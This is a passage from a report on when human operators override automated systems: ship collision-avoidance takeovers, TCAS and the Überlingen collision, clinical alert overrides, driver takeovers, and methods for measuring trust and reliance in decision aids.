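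| Share of takeovers made in time | With warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, one ferry | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds, three ferries | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds, one or three ferries | 100% | 100% |

With 60 seconds, everyone took control in time in all conditions. With 20 seconds, a warning helped people watching three ferries far more than those watching one. The experiment can't separate the effect of extra ferries from that of heavier traffic, because the two always changed together. Each percentage comes from only a handful of runs, so the 0% result may not hold more generally.

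Taking control in time did not guarantee a good result. Cheng and colleagues counted the outcome of a takeover as good if the ferry stayed farther from each boat than their combined length, about 15 metres. Even with 60 seconds available, participants kept that distance in only 25 per cent of runs after five minutes of monitoring and 33 per cent after 30 minutes. In ten runs the collision happened before the participant took over, and in three it happened afterwards. Recording only whether people pressed the button in time would have missed those three.

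The longer monitoring period made participants more bored but had only minor effects on their performance. This is weak reassurance about real supervisors, because half an hour is an eighth of a normal watch and people who have come to a laboratory expect something to happen. In addition, the 20- and 60-second limits apply to small boats in a canal, whereas a loaded tanker may need longer than that just to start turning.

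### The John S. McCain

A change of control can create an emergency. On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait when the crew believed they had lost steering. The destroyer turned to port into the tanker's path, and ten sailors died, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. The accident involved steering control rather than the failure of an autonomous system.

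According to the official findings, reprinted in PassageMaker, a sailor who was moving thrust control to another station, the lee helm, accidentally moved the steering there too. This looked to the helmsman like a loss of steering, but the steering equipment had not failed. The crew had put the system in a backup manual mode, which allowed one station to take the steering unilaterally. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* adds that mismatched throttles produced unbalanced thrust, and that a brief rudder movement from a third station, called "after steering", helped bring the ship into the tanker's path.

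On the Royal Majesty, the officers noticed nothing wrong for a day and a half. The crew of the McCain noticed a problem but mistook it for a breakdown and tried to recover from that, when they needed to find out which station had control. The US Navy found that nobody on the bridge team, including the commanding officer, had proper training in operating the console during a steering emergency.

With supervised autonomy, control might be in more places, since the software, the bridge and a centre ashore may all be able to steer. The NTSB also concluded that reconfiguring the controls close to other vessels had increased the risk of an accident. The McCain's crew could have made the change earlier, in open water. A navigator who overrides a collision-avoidance system often can't act earlier, because the need arises when another ship is near.

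People on the other ship may not be able to help. The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* reports the NTSB's view that the tanker's master could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time.

### Lost skill and unused skill

Automation may also erode the skill that a takeover requires. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". People who rarely steer by hand get worse at it, but they still have to take over in situations the system can't handle. As automation improves, they get less practice and the cases left to them get harder.

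If this is right, loss of skill also raises the threshold for stepping in, because a takeover is less likely to work. Navigators who override fewer doubtful manoeuvres for this reason will sometimes let an unsafe one proceed, so missed overrides will increase even if they judge every situation correctly.

Neither accident is good evidence that automation erodes skill, though both are often taken as warnings about automation. The Royal Majesty's second officer had been licensed since 1984 and had joined the ship, his first with an integrated bridge system, less than six weeks before the grounding. He is unlikely to have forgotten in that time how to identify a buoy or read a radar. He had the skills to discover the error but didn't use them because the map seemed to make them unnecessary. The McCain's crew lacked training in the first place. More practice at steering by hand would have done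 little for either problem.

In the ferry experiment, half the participants were licensed navigators and half regularly played video games, and neither group performed better overall. Wróbel and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between a master's experience and the time needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation. If years of ship handling bring no advantage in a takeover, losing some of that skill may not matter much, though this evidence is indirect.

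But the canal task gave navigators little chance to use their expertise. They steered a small, slow ferry with a joystick, and didn't have to allow for a large ship's momentum or agree on a manoeuvre by radio. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference. The masters' survey measured how quickly they thought they could respond, not how well they handled the ship afterwards.

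To measure loss of skill, researchers would need to test the same navigators' manual ship handling before and after a long period of automated sailing, and compare them with navigators who had kept practising. Crews like those of the *Korsvika* and the *Vikhammer* would be suitable subjects because one crew practised manual crossings and the other hardly ever made them.

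## Overrides in aircraft, hospitals and cars

Researchers have scored only a few dozen override decisions on ships, but records from aircraft, hospitals and cars cover many thousands. Researchers can use these records to test the reasons that navigators give for taking control. The records also show that an override rate is little help in judging whether people were right. Aircraft encounters are the most similar to ship encounters, because two crews, each with its own automation, have to avoid each other.

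### Opposite orders for two aircraft

Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) explains that TCAS tracks nearby aircraft and estimates the time to their closest point of approach. The system first gives a traffic advisory to prepare the crew. If the danger persists, it gives a resolution advisory, an order to change the aircraft's vertical speed, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The resolution advisory is timed on the assumption that the pilot responds after five seconds and then accelerates the aircraft at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

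If both aircraft need an order, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". If the aircraft are at the same height and 36 seconds from a collision, a crew that responds as the designers assumed will climb or descend about 740 feet in that time.

| First crew | Second crew | Vertical gap after 36 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its order | Follows its order | About 1,480 feet |
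| Follows its order | Stays level | About 740 feet |
| Follows its order | Does the opposite | None |

A crew that ignores an order halves the gap between the two aircraft, and a crew that does the opposite removes it. In the second case, the other crew flies towards the danger by obeying a system that works properly.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. They collided, killing all 71 people aboard. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

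| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb, as the crew begins to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew soon complies |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller misses the call |
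| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The captain replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller.

The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, though either plan could have worked by itself. Simulations showed that the first TCAS orders would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted.

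The investigators suggested three possible reasons for the captain's choice, but could not tell which applied. He may have had great confidence in the controller, had reservations about TCAS, or not known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the complementary order. Only the second is distrust of the system. The Tupolev's manual did not make clear whether to follow TCAS or the controller, since one passage prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order and another described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions. The crew had taken a TCAS course but had never practised responding to it in a simulator.

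### How often pilots follow the orders

Under current international guidance, pilots should follow every resolution advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski, of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, examined a year of radar data from the busiest parts of European airspace to see whether pilots comply (*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, 2022).

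They scored the responses in two ways. The strict method checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed eight seconds after the order. The second allows for five seconds of reaction time and a realistic rate of acceleration. The table combines their results for 1,029 orders to climb, descend or level off.

| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | With time to react |
|---|---|---|
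| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Followed too weakly | Not a separate category | 31% |
| Not followed | 24% | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

FlightGlobal reported the result of the strict method, in which a third of pilots appeared to do the opposite of what TCAS told them, but most of these pilots were only slow to change direction. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS orders it to level off, a pilot who responds exactly as the designers assumed will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after eight seconds, which the strict method counts as an opposite response. The Storfjorden experiment had a similar timing problem, because an officer who started a sound manoeuvre early received a false positive.

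Even by the more generous method, crews fully followed only 31 per cent of the 270 orders to climb or descend, and did nothing or the opposite in 27 per cent. In the closest encounters, seven crews that followed such an order passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of about 460 feet, compared with about 280 feet for 26 crews that did not respond. The samples are small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

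### Having the other aircraft in sight

EUROCONTROL also asked pilots why they departed from the orders. *TCAS RA Survey* summarises 3,800 responses from 90 countries, covering the five years to 2017. It estimates that pilots did not follow about 11 per cent of orders. This is close to the 10 per cent of pilots in the radar data who did nothing or did the opposite, although the surveyed pilots may have used a different definition of not following an order.

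The most common reason, in 45 per cent of cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft or was already avoiding it. In another 15 per cent the order ended before the pilot could respond, and in 11 per cent the aircraft was too close to the ground. The analysts thought that about 38 per cent of the departures from orders might be legitimate, but they did not accept seeing the other aircraft as a valid reason.

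These pilots depart from the order because they feel sure about the other aircraft, unlike the navigators who override because they doubt what another ship will do. But seeing an aircraft does not reveal what its crew is about to do. In 2011 the crew of a Finnair Boeing 757 kept descending when TCAS ordered them to climb, and reported having the other aircraft in sight throughout. The other crew had obeyed an order to descend, and TCAS then had to tell them to climb instead. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's navigator said of the Boeing, "It is going to pass beneath us!" less than half a minute before the two aircraft collided.

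Pilots nevertheless have some reason to think an order is unnecessary. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of American radar data in which 51 per cent of orders came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Pilots in the United States may disregard an order if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can stay clear. An override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of danger. However, following an unnecessary order usually changes an aircraft's height by only a few hundred feet, so obeying TCAS can be the right policy even if most of its orders are unnecessary.

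Pilots' responses also vary with the encounter. In simulations of dangerous encounters, Londner and Moss found that models may underestimate the risk of collision if they use the same response rate for every encounter. Models of ships could also underestimate this risk if officers override most often in the kinds of traffic where the planner works best.

### A system that waits until the last moment

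Some fighter jets carry an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* describes how it briefly takes control and corrects the flight path, for example when a pilot has lost consciousness in a hard turn. According to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, the system received credit for saving its first F-16 from hitting the ground in Syria.

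Auto-GCAS acts only after a pilot who was aware of the danger would normally have pulled up, so pilots have few needless interventions to resent. Test pilots' trust depended on this lack of nuisance activations, on an escape manoeuvre like the one they would have flown, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability. Norwegian ferry crews similarly ask whether the automation does what they would do.

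A survey of 142 operational fighter pilots also linked trust to the pilot's characteristics, what the pilot had learned about the system, and the situation. Both studies concerned attitudes, so they do not show whether pilots who trusted Auto-GCAS less would have interfered with it more. Auto-GCAS also has an easier task than TCAS or a ship's planner, because it avoids terrain and does not have to predict what another aircraft or ship will do.

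### When most alerts are false

In medicine, software may warn a doctor that a drug could interact with another or harm the patient's kidneys. The doctor overrides the alert by prescribing the drug anyway. This is appropriate if the alert is wrong or doesn't matter for that patient.

Clinicians override medication alerts very often. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that providers overrode 98 per cent of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports an override rate of up to 90 per cent for interaction alerts, and attributes it partly to low clinical relevance and poor visual design.

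High override rates can be reasonable if nearly all the alerts are false. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers checked 382 alerts against patients' records and judged only 28, or 7.3 per cent, clinically relevant. At that rate, a doctor who responded correctly to every alert would accept 73 out of 1,000 and override the other 927, or about 93 per cent.

An override rate of 98 per cent would be too high. If 73 in every 1,000 alerts are relevant, a doctor who accepts only 20 would dismiss at least 53 relevant ones. A doctor can override 98 per cent of alerts without dismissing any relevant ones only if no more than 2 per cent are relevant. The true share of relevant alerts is uncertain, because the reviewers looked only at 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and alerts for other drugs may be more useful.

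But if doctors can't tell the relevant alerts from the others, the threshold for intervening implies that they should accept every alert when missing a relevant one does more than about 13 times as much harm as needlessly changing a prescription (927 ÷ 73). A high override rate is therefore reasonable only if doctors can pick out the relevant alerts or if missing one does fairly little harm.

In two other studies, reviewers judged the overrides themselves. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug-interaction alerts in primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys.

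| | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Reviewed overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 60% of 24,849 | 68% of 496 |
| Kidney alerts | 78% of 4,120 | 29% of 289 |

If the reviewed overrides were typical, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 19 of every 100 interaction alerts and 55 of every 100 kidney alerts. The override rates for the two kinds of alert differ much less. The estimate for interaction alerts may be too high, because the reviewers sampled only the 62 providers who overrode most often. The Harvard practices had screened out many unimportant warnings, which may help explain why their clinicians accepted more of the warnings that remained.

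More specific alerts can do even better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37 per cent. They overrode 60 per cent when the patient had taken such a drug before, but only 4 per cent otherwise. Nobody reviewed whether the overrides were right. Clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had coped with the drug once would do so again. If so, they were using information about the patient, much as a ferry captain uses knowledge of local customs, and general distrust of the software explains few of the overrides.

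How often people override software also depends on how much authority it has. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97 per cent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54 per cent and reminders 1 per cent. Some of this difference may reflect the severity of the problems, because doctors have more reason to heed an alert about a dangerous prescription.

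### Takeovers on the road

Many cars now steer and control their speed while the driver supervises, which is similar to supervised autonomy on a ship. According to *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025), California has collected over 160,000 records of disengagements from companies that test automated vehicles. A disengagement is any exit from automated mode in which a person has to step in, whether because the system detected a fault or for safety reasons. The total is hard to interpret because it mixes necessary takeovers with precautionary ones.

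*Learning from Disengagements* (2025) describes remote-driving tests in which a safety driver in the car overrides a human driver at a control station by pressing a pedal or moving the steering wheel. Comparing these overrides with overrides of self-driving software in similar traffic could show how much distrust of machines adds to ordinary caution.

The best recent evidence on everyday driving comes from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, with video and vehicle data from ten seconds before to ten seconds after each one. They then excluded unclear cases and takeovers in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction, which left 6,206, or 38 per cent. Most of the original takeovers were therefore poor evidence that the driver objected to anything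 the car was doing.

Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 cases with signs of danger, such as small safety margins or hard braking. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of these, the recorded data missed or misrepresented a vehicle that was visible on the video, a failure that would justify distrust of the sensors. In 82 cases, the immediate problem was another vehicle suddenly cutting in front. The categories can overlap, and nobody asked the drivers why they took over.

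Wang and Zhou also used the data to test whether people step in when automation behaves differently from a human. They fitted a model to how drivers braked after takeovers, then compared it with what the car had done beforehand. They measured urgency by dividing the closing speed by the remaining gap. A car closing at 5 metres per second with 50 metres left has an urgency of 0.10 per second. If a typical driver would have braked enough to reduce this to 0.09, the car's excess urgency is 0.01 per second.

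Each extra 0.01 was associated with about 20 per cent higher odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second, after allowing for speed and the urgency itself. This supports what the ferry crews and the AIM navigators said about judging a system by their own standards. However, including this effect improved the model's predictions only slightly, raising its score from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

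The danger often continued briefly after the driver took control. In 78.5 per cent of the 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. The conflict took a median of about two seconds to resolve. The recordings can't show whether the car would have braked in time by itself, so even among these takeovers it is unclear which were needed.

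### Which comparisons hold for ships

The largest difference between aircraft and ships is the time available to decide. The Überlingen crews had 36 seconds after their TCAS orders, while the officer on the eastbound ship in the stand-on example had about 15 minutes. The BFU argues that pilots must obey TCAS because they have no better basis for a decision. An officer with several minutes can watch the radar for longer or call the other ship, so the case for unquestioning obedience to a ship's planner is much weaker. Auto-GCAS's delay before acting is also a poor model for ships, because Rule 8 requires early action and a large ship may need minutes to turn.

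Ships' planners do not send each other complementary orders either. The COLREGs assign each ship a role, but an officer who follows the planner cannot be sure that the other ship's software has chosen a matching manoeuvre. An override at sea therefore doesn't break a coordinated pair of manoeuvres the way one did at Überlingen, though two sensible plans can still cancel each other out, as in the stand-on example. The difference from aviation is smaller than it seems, because only one aircraft received an order in 84 per cent of the encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski studied.

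The arithmetic of false alerts is the same at any speed, but hospital override rates would be a poor guide to how often navigators override automated manoeuvres. A doctor overrides an alert by carrying on with the original plan, while a navigator who overrides a manoeuvre usually has to find a better one. The doctor is more like an officer who silences a collision warning and holds course.

Driving offers the most direct lesson for keeping records. If ferry operators log every manual override, as the Lavik–Oppedal contract requires, the total will include overrides for practice crossings and planned manoeuvres as well as those made because the navigator disagreed with the system. To tell these apart, operators would also need to record the navigator's reason and the manoeuvre the system was about to make.

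## Measuring trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so researchers need both a questionnaire on what navigators think of the system and a log of their overrides. To judge whether trust or reliance is well calibrated, they also need to know when the system was right.

### Twelve statements about a machine

The most common measure of trust in automation is a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system".

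To develop the scale described in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) gathered words from dictionaries, earlier questionnaires and seven students of linguistics or English. Then 120 people rated how closely 96 of the words related to trust or to distrust. The two sets of ratings were strongly negatively correlated (about −0.95), so the researchers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. But this correlation shows only that the words have opposite meanings, and an officer can still trust a planner around large ships while distrusting it around kayaks.

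Under the original scoring, researchers reverse the five distrust ratings, so that 7 becomes 1 and 6 becomes 2, and then average all 12 ratings. Suppose an officer who has barely seen the system averages 2 on both the trust and the distrust statements. Another officer, who knows the system well and has seen it perform both well and badly, averages 4.5 for trust and 5.5 for distrust. Both get an overall score of 3.67, so the score doesn't distinguish an officer with no opinion from one with strong, mixed opinions.

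The alternative is to report trust and distrust separately. According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), Spain and colleagues found in 2008 that the two were distinct but related factors. In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested this on 1,485 people, who each watched a video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system worked well and the other failed, for instance by apparently not slowing down for a pedestrian. Trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70, where −1 would mean they were perfect opposites. A model with two dimensions fitted the answers better than a model with one, but it missed one of the researchers' three targets for good fit.

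The wording might be partly responsible, because people sometimes misread or ignore negative statements, which can make those statements look like a separate dimension. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but still recommend two scores. Two scores seem sensible either way, because they preserve the difference between the officers in the example and require no extra questions.

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings. A score above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system, and comparing scores for two systems is safer. Researchers also often change the scale, and *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) points out that such changes can easily undermine a validated measure.

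The abbreviation TiA does not always identify which questionnaire a study used. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists 19 statements by Körber, but some researchers also use the abbreviation for the Jian scale, which has different statements. Körber's statements cover whether the system's state was clear and whether its developers are trustworthy, so they provide more information about process and purpose, two of the three bases of trust that Lee and See distinguish.

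### Sixty-six mariners and an assistant that was always right

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, the Antwerp survey by Jirak and colleagues, measured trust with a modified Jian scale. The researchers dropped the statement about familiarity and used five-point ratings instead of seven-point ones. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. They rated the assistant after a simple encounter, then again after one in dense traffic with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy.

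The trust statements had a reliability of 0.91 in the simple encounter and 0.94 in the dense one. These figures are Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of related statements. For k statements with an average correlation r between them, it is roughly

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The 11 trust statements had an average correlation of about 0.5. The eight statements about the quality of the explanations had alphas of only 0.63 and 0.61, which imply average correlations below 0.2.

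Answers to the explanation statements probably agreed so poorly because the statements covered different things, including whether the output was distracting, whether it was predictable, and whether the respondent would override the assistant if they disagreed with it. An officer can understand an explanation and still intend to override, so one average score has no clear meaning. Jirak and colleagues found three separate factors in the answers. They also reversed the scoring of the statement that the outputs were "very predictable" because it correlated negatively with the others, which made predictability count against the assistant.

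On the trust scale, respondents mostly disagreed with the distrust statements (median rating 2 out of 5) and were neutral about the trust statements (median 3). The description of the scoring is muddled, since the researchers say they reversed the statements they call positively worded. This doesn't affect the pattern, because reversing a 3 on a five-point scale still gives a 3. The pattern fits people who have little against an assistant but have not yet seen enough to trust it.

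Average trust was almost identical in the two encounters (p = 0.936). With 66 people, the average change is unlikely to have been more than about a quarter of the standard deviation of individual changes. Some people's trust may have risen while other people's fell.

The scale can detect large differences between systems. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, the trust score was 4.6 for the good chatbot and 2.0 for the bad one. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports differences in trust of 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations between written descriptions of systems that performed well and descriptions of systems that performed badly. But in the Antwerp survey, the assistant gave correct advice in both encounters, so respondents had little reason to trust it less in dense traffic.

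Stable trust is therefore the more likely explanation, although the survey may have missed smaller changes. Its statements about whether a system is deceptive or dependable are general, so an officer could give the same answers twice while doubting that the assistant could cope with the fishing boat. Everyone also saw the simple encounter first, so growing familiarity might have offset any loss of trust caused by the traffic. A better test would vary the order, make some of the advice wrong, and include a question about each proposed manoeuvre.

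In written comments, respondents raised concerns that an average score can't show, including faulty sensors, GPS jamming, false GPS signals and whether the assistant could handle a sequence of encounters. They also feared that junior officers would stop learning to judge traffic for themselves. Others expected the assistant to save time and give young officers confidence.

### Alerts, silence and glances

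Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance from reliance, and each needs its own behavioural measure. Compliance is the share of alerts or recommendations that an officer acts on. Reliance can be measured as the share of periods without alerts or recommendations in which the officer doesn't check the traffic independently.

Suppose two officers each approve 18 of 20 proposed manoeuvres. One makes an independent check in 6 of 60 quiet periods, and the other in 48. Both have a compliance rate of 90 per cent, but their reliance rates are 90 and 20 per cent. A study that recorded only their responses to proposals would not detect this difference. Yet the officer who checks more often is much more likely to notice a boat that the system has missed.

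To find out whether reliance is safe, researchers must include some failures that trigger no alert. In the canal-ferry experiment, people watching three ferries often reacted too late without a warning. If the experiment had tested only takeovers after a warning, they would have looked like fairly good supervisors.

Checking is also an imperfect sign of distrust, because keeping a lookout is part of the job. Intervention time is just as ambiguous. Operators may intervene quickly because they are impatient with a plan's timing, as in the Storfjorden experiment, or slowly because they trust the system, are confused or are busy with another task.

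Eye trackers can record checks that don't involve touching the controls, such as a glance at the radar. They can't show whether the officer understood what was on the screen, and a busy officer may look less often without trusting the system more. Researchers can also measure brain activity. Zhang and colleagues' toolkit for research on autonomous ships includes EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp, and fNIRS, which uses light to track oxygen in the brain's blood supply.

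To validate gaze or brain activity as a measure of trust, researchers would have to show that it changes with the system's reliability while the officer's workload stays the same. Scharowski and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies that link trust with regions involved in reward and prediction, and distrust with regions involved in intense emotion. This supports treating trust and distrust as different, but it doesn't give researchers a way to measure trust on a ship's bridge. For now, gaze and brain activity are better suited to studying attention and workload.

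### One hundred decisions

The agreement rate is the share of decisions in which a person's final choice matches the system's advice. It is easy to measure but is a weak measure of calibration. Suppose two officers each handle 100 encounters, each with one right and one wrong option. For each encounter, they write down their own plan, see the aid's advice, and then make a final choice. Each officer's own plan is right 70 times, and the aid is right 80 times.

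| Officer's own plan | Aid's advice | Encounters | Officer A follows the advice | Officer B follows the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 17 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **88** | **88** |

Both officers agree with the aid 88 times and switch to its answer 18 times, so their agreement and switching rates are identical. But Officer A is right 76 times and Officer B 86 times. Officer A would have done better by always following the aid.

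Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures that separate these officers:

Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person was wrong and the advice right

Relative self-reliance = right decisions kept / cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

Some measures of reliance leave out cases where the person and the aid agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid or on their own judgement.

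| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance of right advice | 72 | 77 |
| Correct rejection of wrong advice | 4 | 9 |
| Over-reliance: accepts wrong advice | 16 | 11 |
| Under-reliance: rejects right advice | 8 | 3 |
| Relative AI reliance | 12/20 = 60% | 17/20 = 85% |
| Relative self-reliance | 4/10 = 40% | 9/10 = 90% |

Officer A accepted 72 of the 80 correct recommendations (90 per cent), but 60 of these only confirmed the officer's own plan. When the aid and the officer disagreed, Officer A followed right and wrong advice equally often, 60 per cent of the time, and so did no better than chance at telling them apart.

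Both measures are necessary, because someone who never changes their mind has perfect relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice that was wrong half the time. When the advice came without explanations, participants' relative self-reliance was 72 per cent, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants switched in only 30 per cent of cases when the advice was right and their first answer was wrong, and in 28 per cent when the advice was wrong and their first answer was right. They seem mostly to have kept their first answer, whatever the aid advised.

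An intervention can also improve one measure while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples increased relative AI reliance but reduced relative self-reliance. An agreement rate would show only that people accepted more advice, not that they accepted more bad advice as well.

Asking people for a decision before showing them the advice may make them think harder or become attached to their first answer, so they may behave differently from an officer who sees the system's plan straight away. Researchers must also hide the advice until the person has decided, and they may not always have done so in the AIM trials.

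Ship manoeuvres also can't always be classed as right or wrong, and many navigators in those trials planned the same kind of manoeuvre as AIM but at a different time. Before calculating either measure, researchers have to decide how different two turns must be to count as a disagreement, and how to treat cases where both are safe.

### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

Officer A's poor results could come from following the aid too often or too rarely, or from following it in the wrong encounters. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to separate these problems. It defines the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the aid. For both officers, the level is 18 out of 30, or 60 per cent.

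The method compares a person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's plan and the aid's. In the example, the ideal decision-maker would be right 90 times, because both plans are wrong in the other ten encounters. Always following the aid, the better of the two fixed policies, gives 80 correct decisions, so choosing between the plans can add at most 10.

An ideal decision-maker who could follow the aid in only 18 disagreements would use all 18 where its advice was right, and score 88. Guo and colleagues use this figure to divide the loss into two parts:

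Reliance loss = (90 − 88) / 10 = 0.2

Discrimination loss for Officer A = (88 − 76) / 10 = 1.2

Discrimination loss for Officer B = (88 − 86) / 10 = 0.2

Both officers follow the aid slightly too seldom, but this does little harm to their performance. Officer A's main problem is following it in the wrong encounters. Encouraging Officer A to trust the aid more would do little to solve this, but information about where the aid tends to fail might help.

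The calculation assumes that an ideal officer could always tell from the information on the bridge which plan was right, though this is rarely possible. If the information gave no clue, the ideal officer would also score 80, by always following the aid, and it would be unfair to blame a real officer for missing the other ten.

The severity of different mistakes also matters, as it does for the threshold for overriding, so Guo and colleagues measure losses in terms of payoffs. Suppose that following the aid's wrong advice is dangerous and counts as a loss of 20, while following an officer's own wrong plan wastes only time and counts as a loss of 1. Leaving aside the encounters where both are wrong, the total loss is 200 for always following the aid, 20 for always ignoring it, 128 for Officer A's choices and 23 for Officer B's. Even Officer B would then do slightly better by always ignoring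 the aid, despite being right more often with it than without it.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with AI advice. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

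### How well stated trust predicts behaviour

Stated trust is a good predictor of what people say they will do. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, statistical models that included trust scores explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in people's intentions to use an AI system. But participants had only read about the system. They also rated their trust and their intentions one after the other, so some of the link may reflect a wish to be consistent.

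The link is weaker when people have to make decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so stated reliance explained about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed it. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance, as one would expect if distrust leads to checking.

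Schemmer and colleagues found an even weaker link between stated trust and whether people relied on the AI in the right cases. When stated trust was one standard deviation higher, relative AI reliance was only 0.06 standard deviations higher and relative self-reliance was 0.05 lower. More trusting people were slightly more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong. Participants rated their trust after making their decisions, so their experience with the advice could have affected the ratings.

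These results are consistent with the low correlations between trust and compliance in Pharmer and colleagues' nautical experiments. Questionnaires are still useful, because a low trust score can alert a shipping company to a problem that an override log doesn't show, such as officers leaving a system running only because they fear a penalty. But a rise in trust after a training course would be poor evidence that officers had become better at deciding when to override.

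### What to record on a ship

A sound maritime study needs enough information to judge both the system's plan and the officer's alternative. For each encounter, researchers should record:

- the officer's own plan before the proposal appears, in some runs but not all, to show whether asking for it changes the decision
- the system's proposal, and a simulation of what would have happened if the ship had followed it
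- what the officer did and when, and whether this changed the direction, size or only the timing of the manoeuvre
- verdicts on both plans from independent experts who don't know which one came from the system
- independent checks during quiet periods, including some in which the system has missed a danger
- separate ratings of trust and distrust.

Officers should also estimate the probabilities from the stand-on example, which are the probability q that the other ship fails to give way and the probability r that the system copes badly if that happens. Recording both would separate doubt about the other ship from distrust of the system, which an override log or a general trust score can't do.

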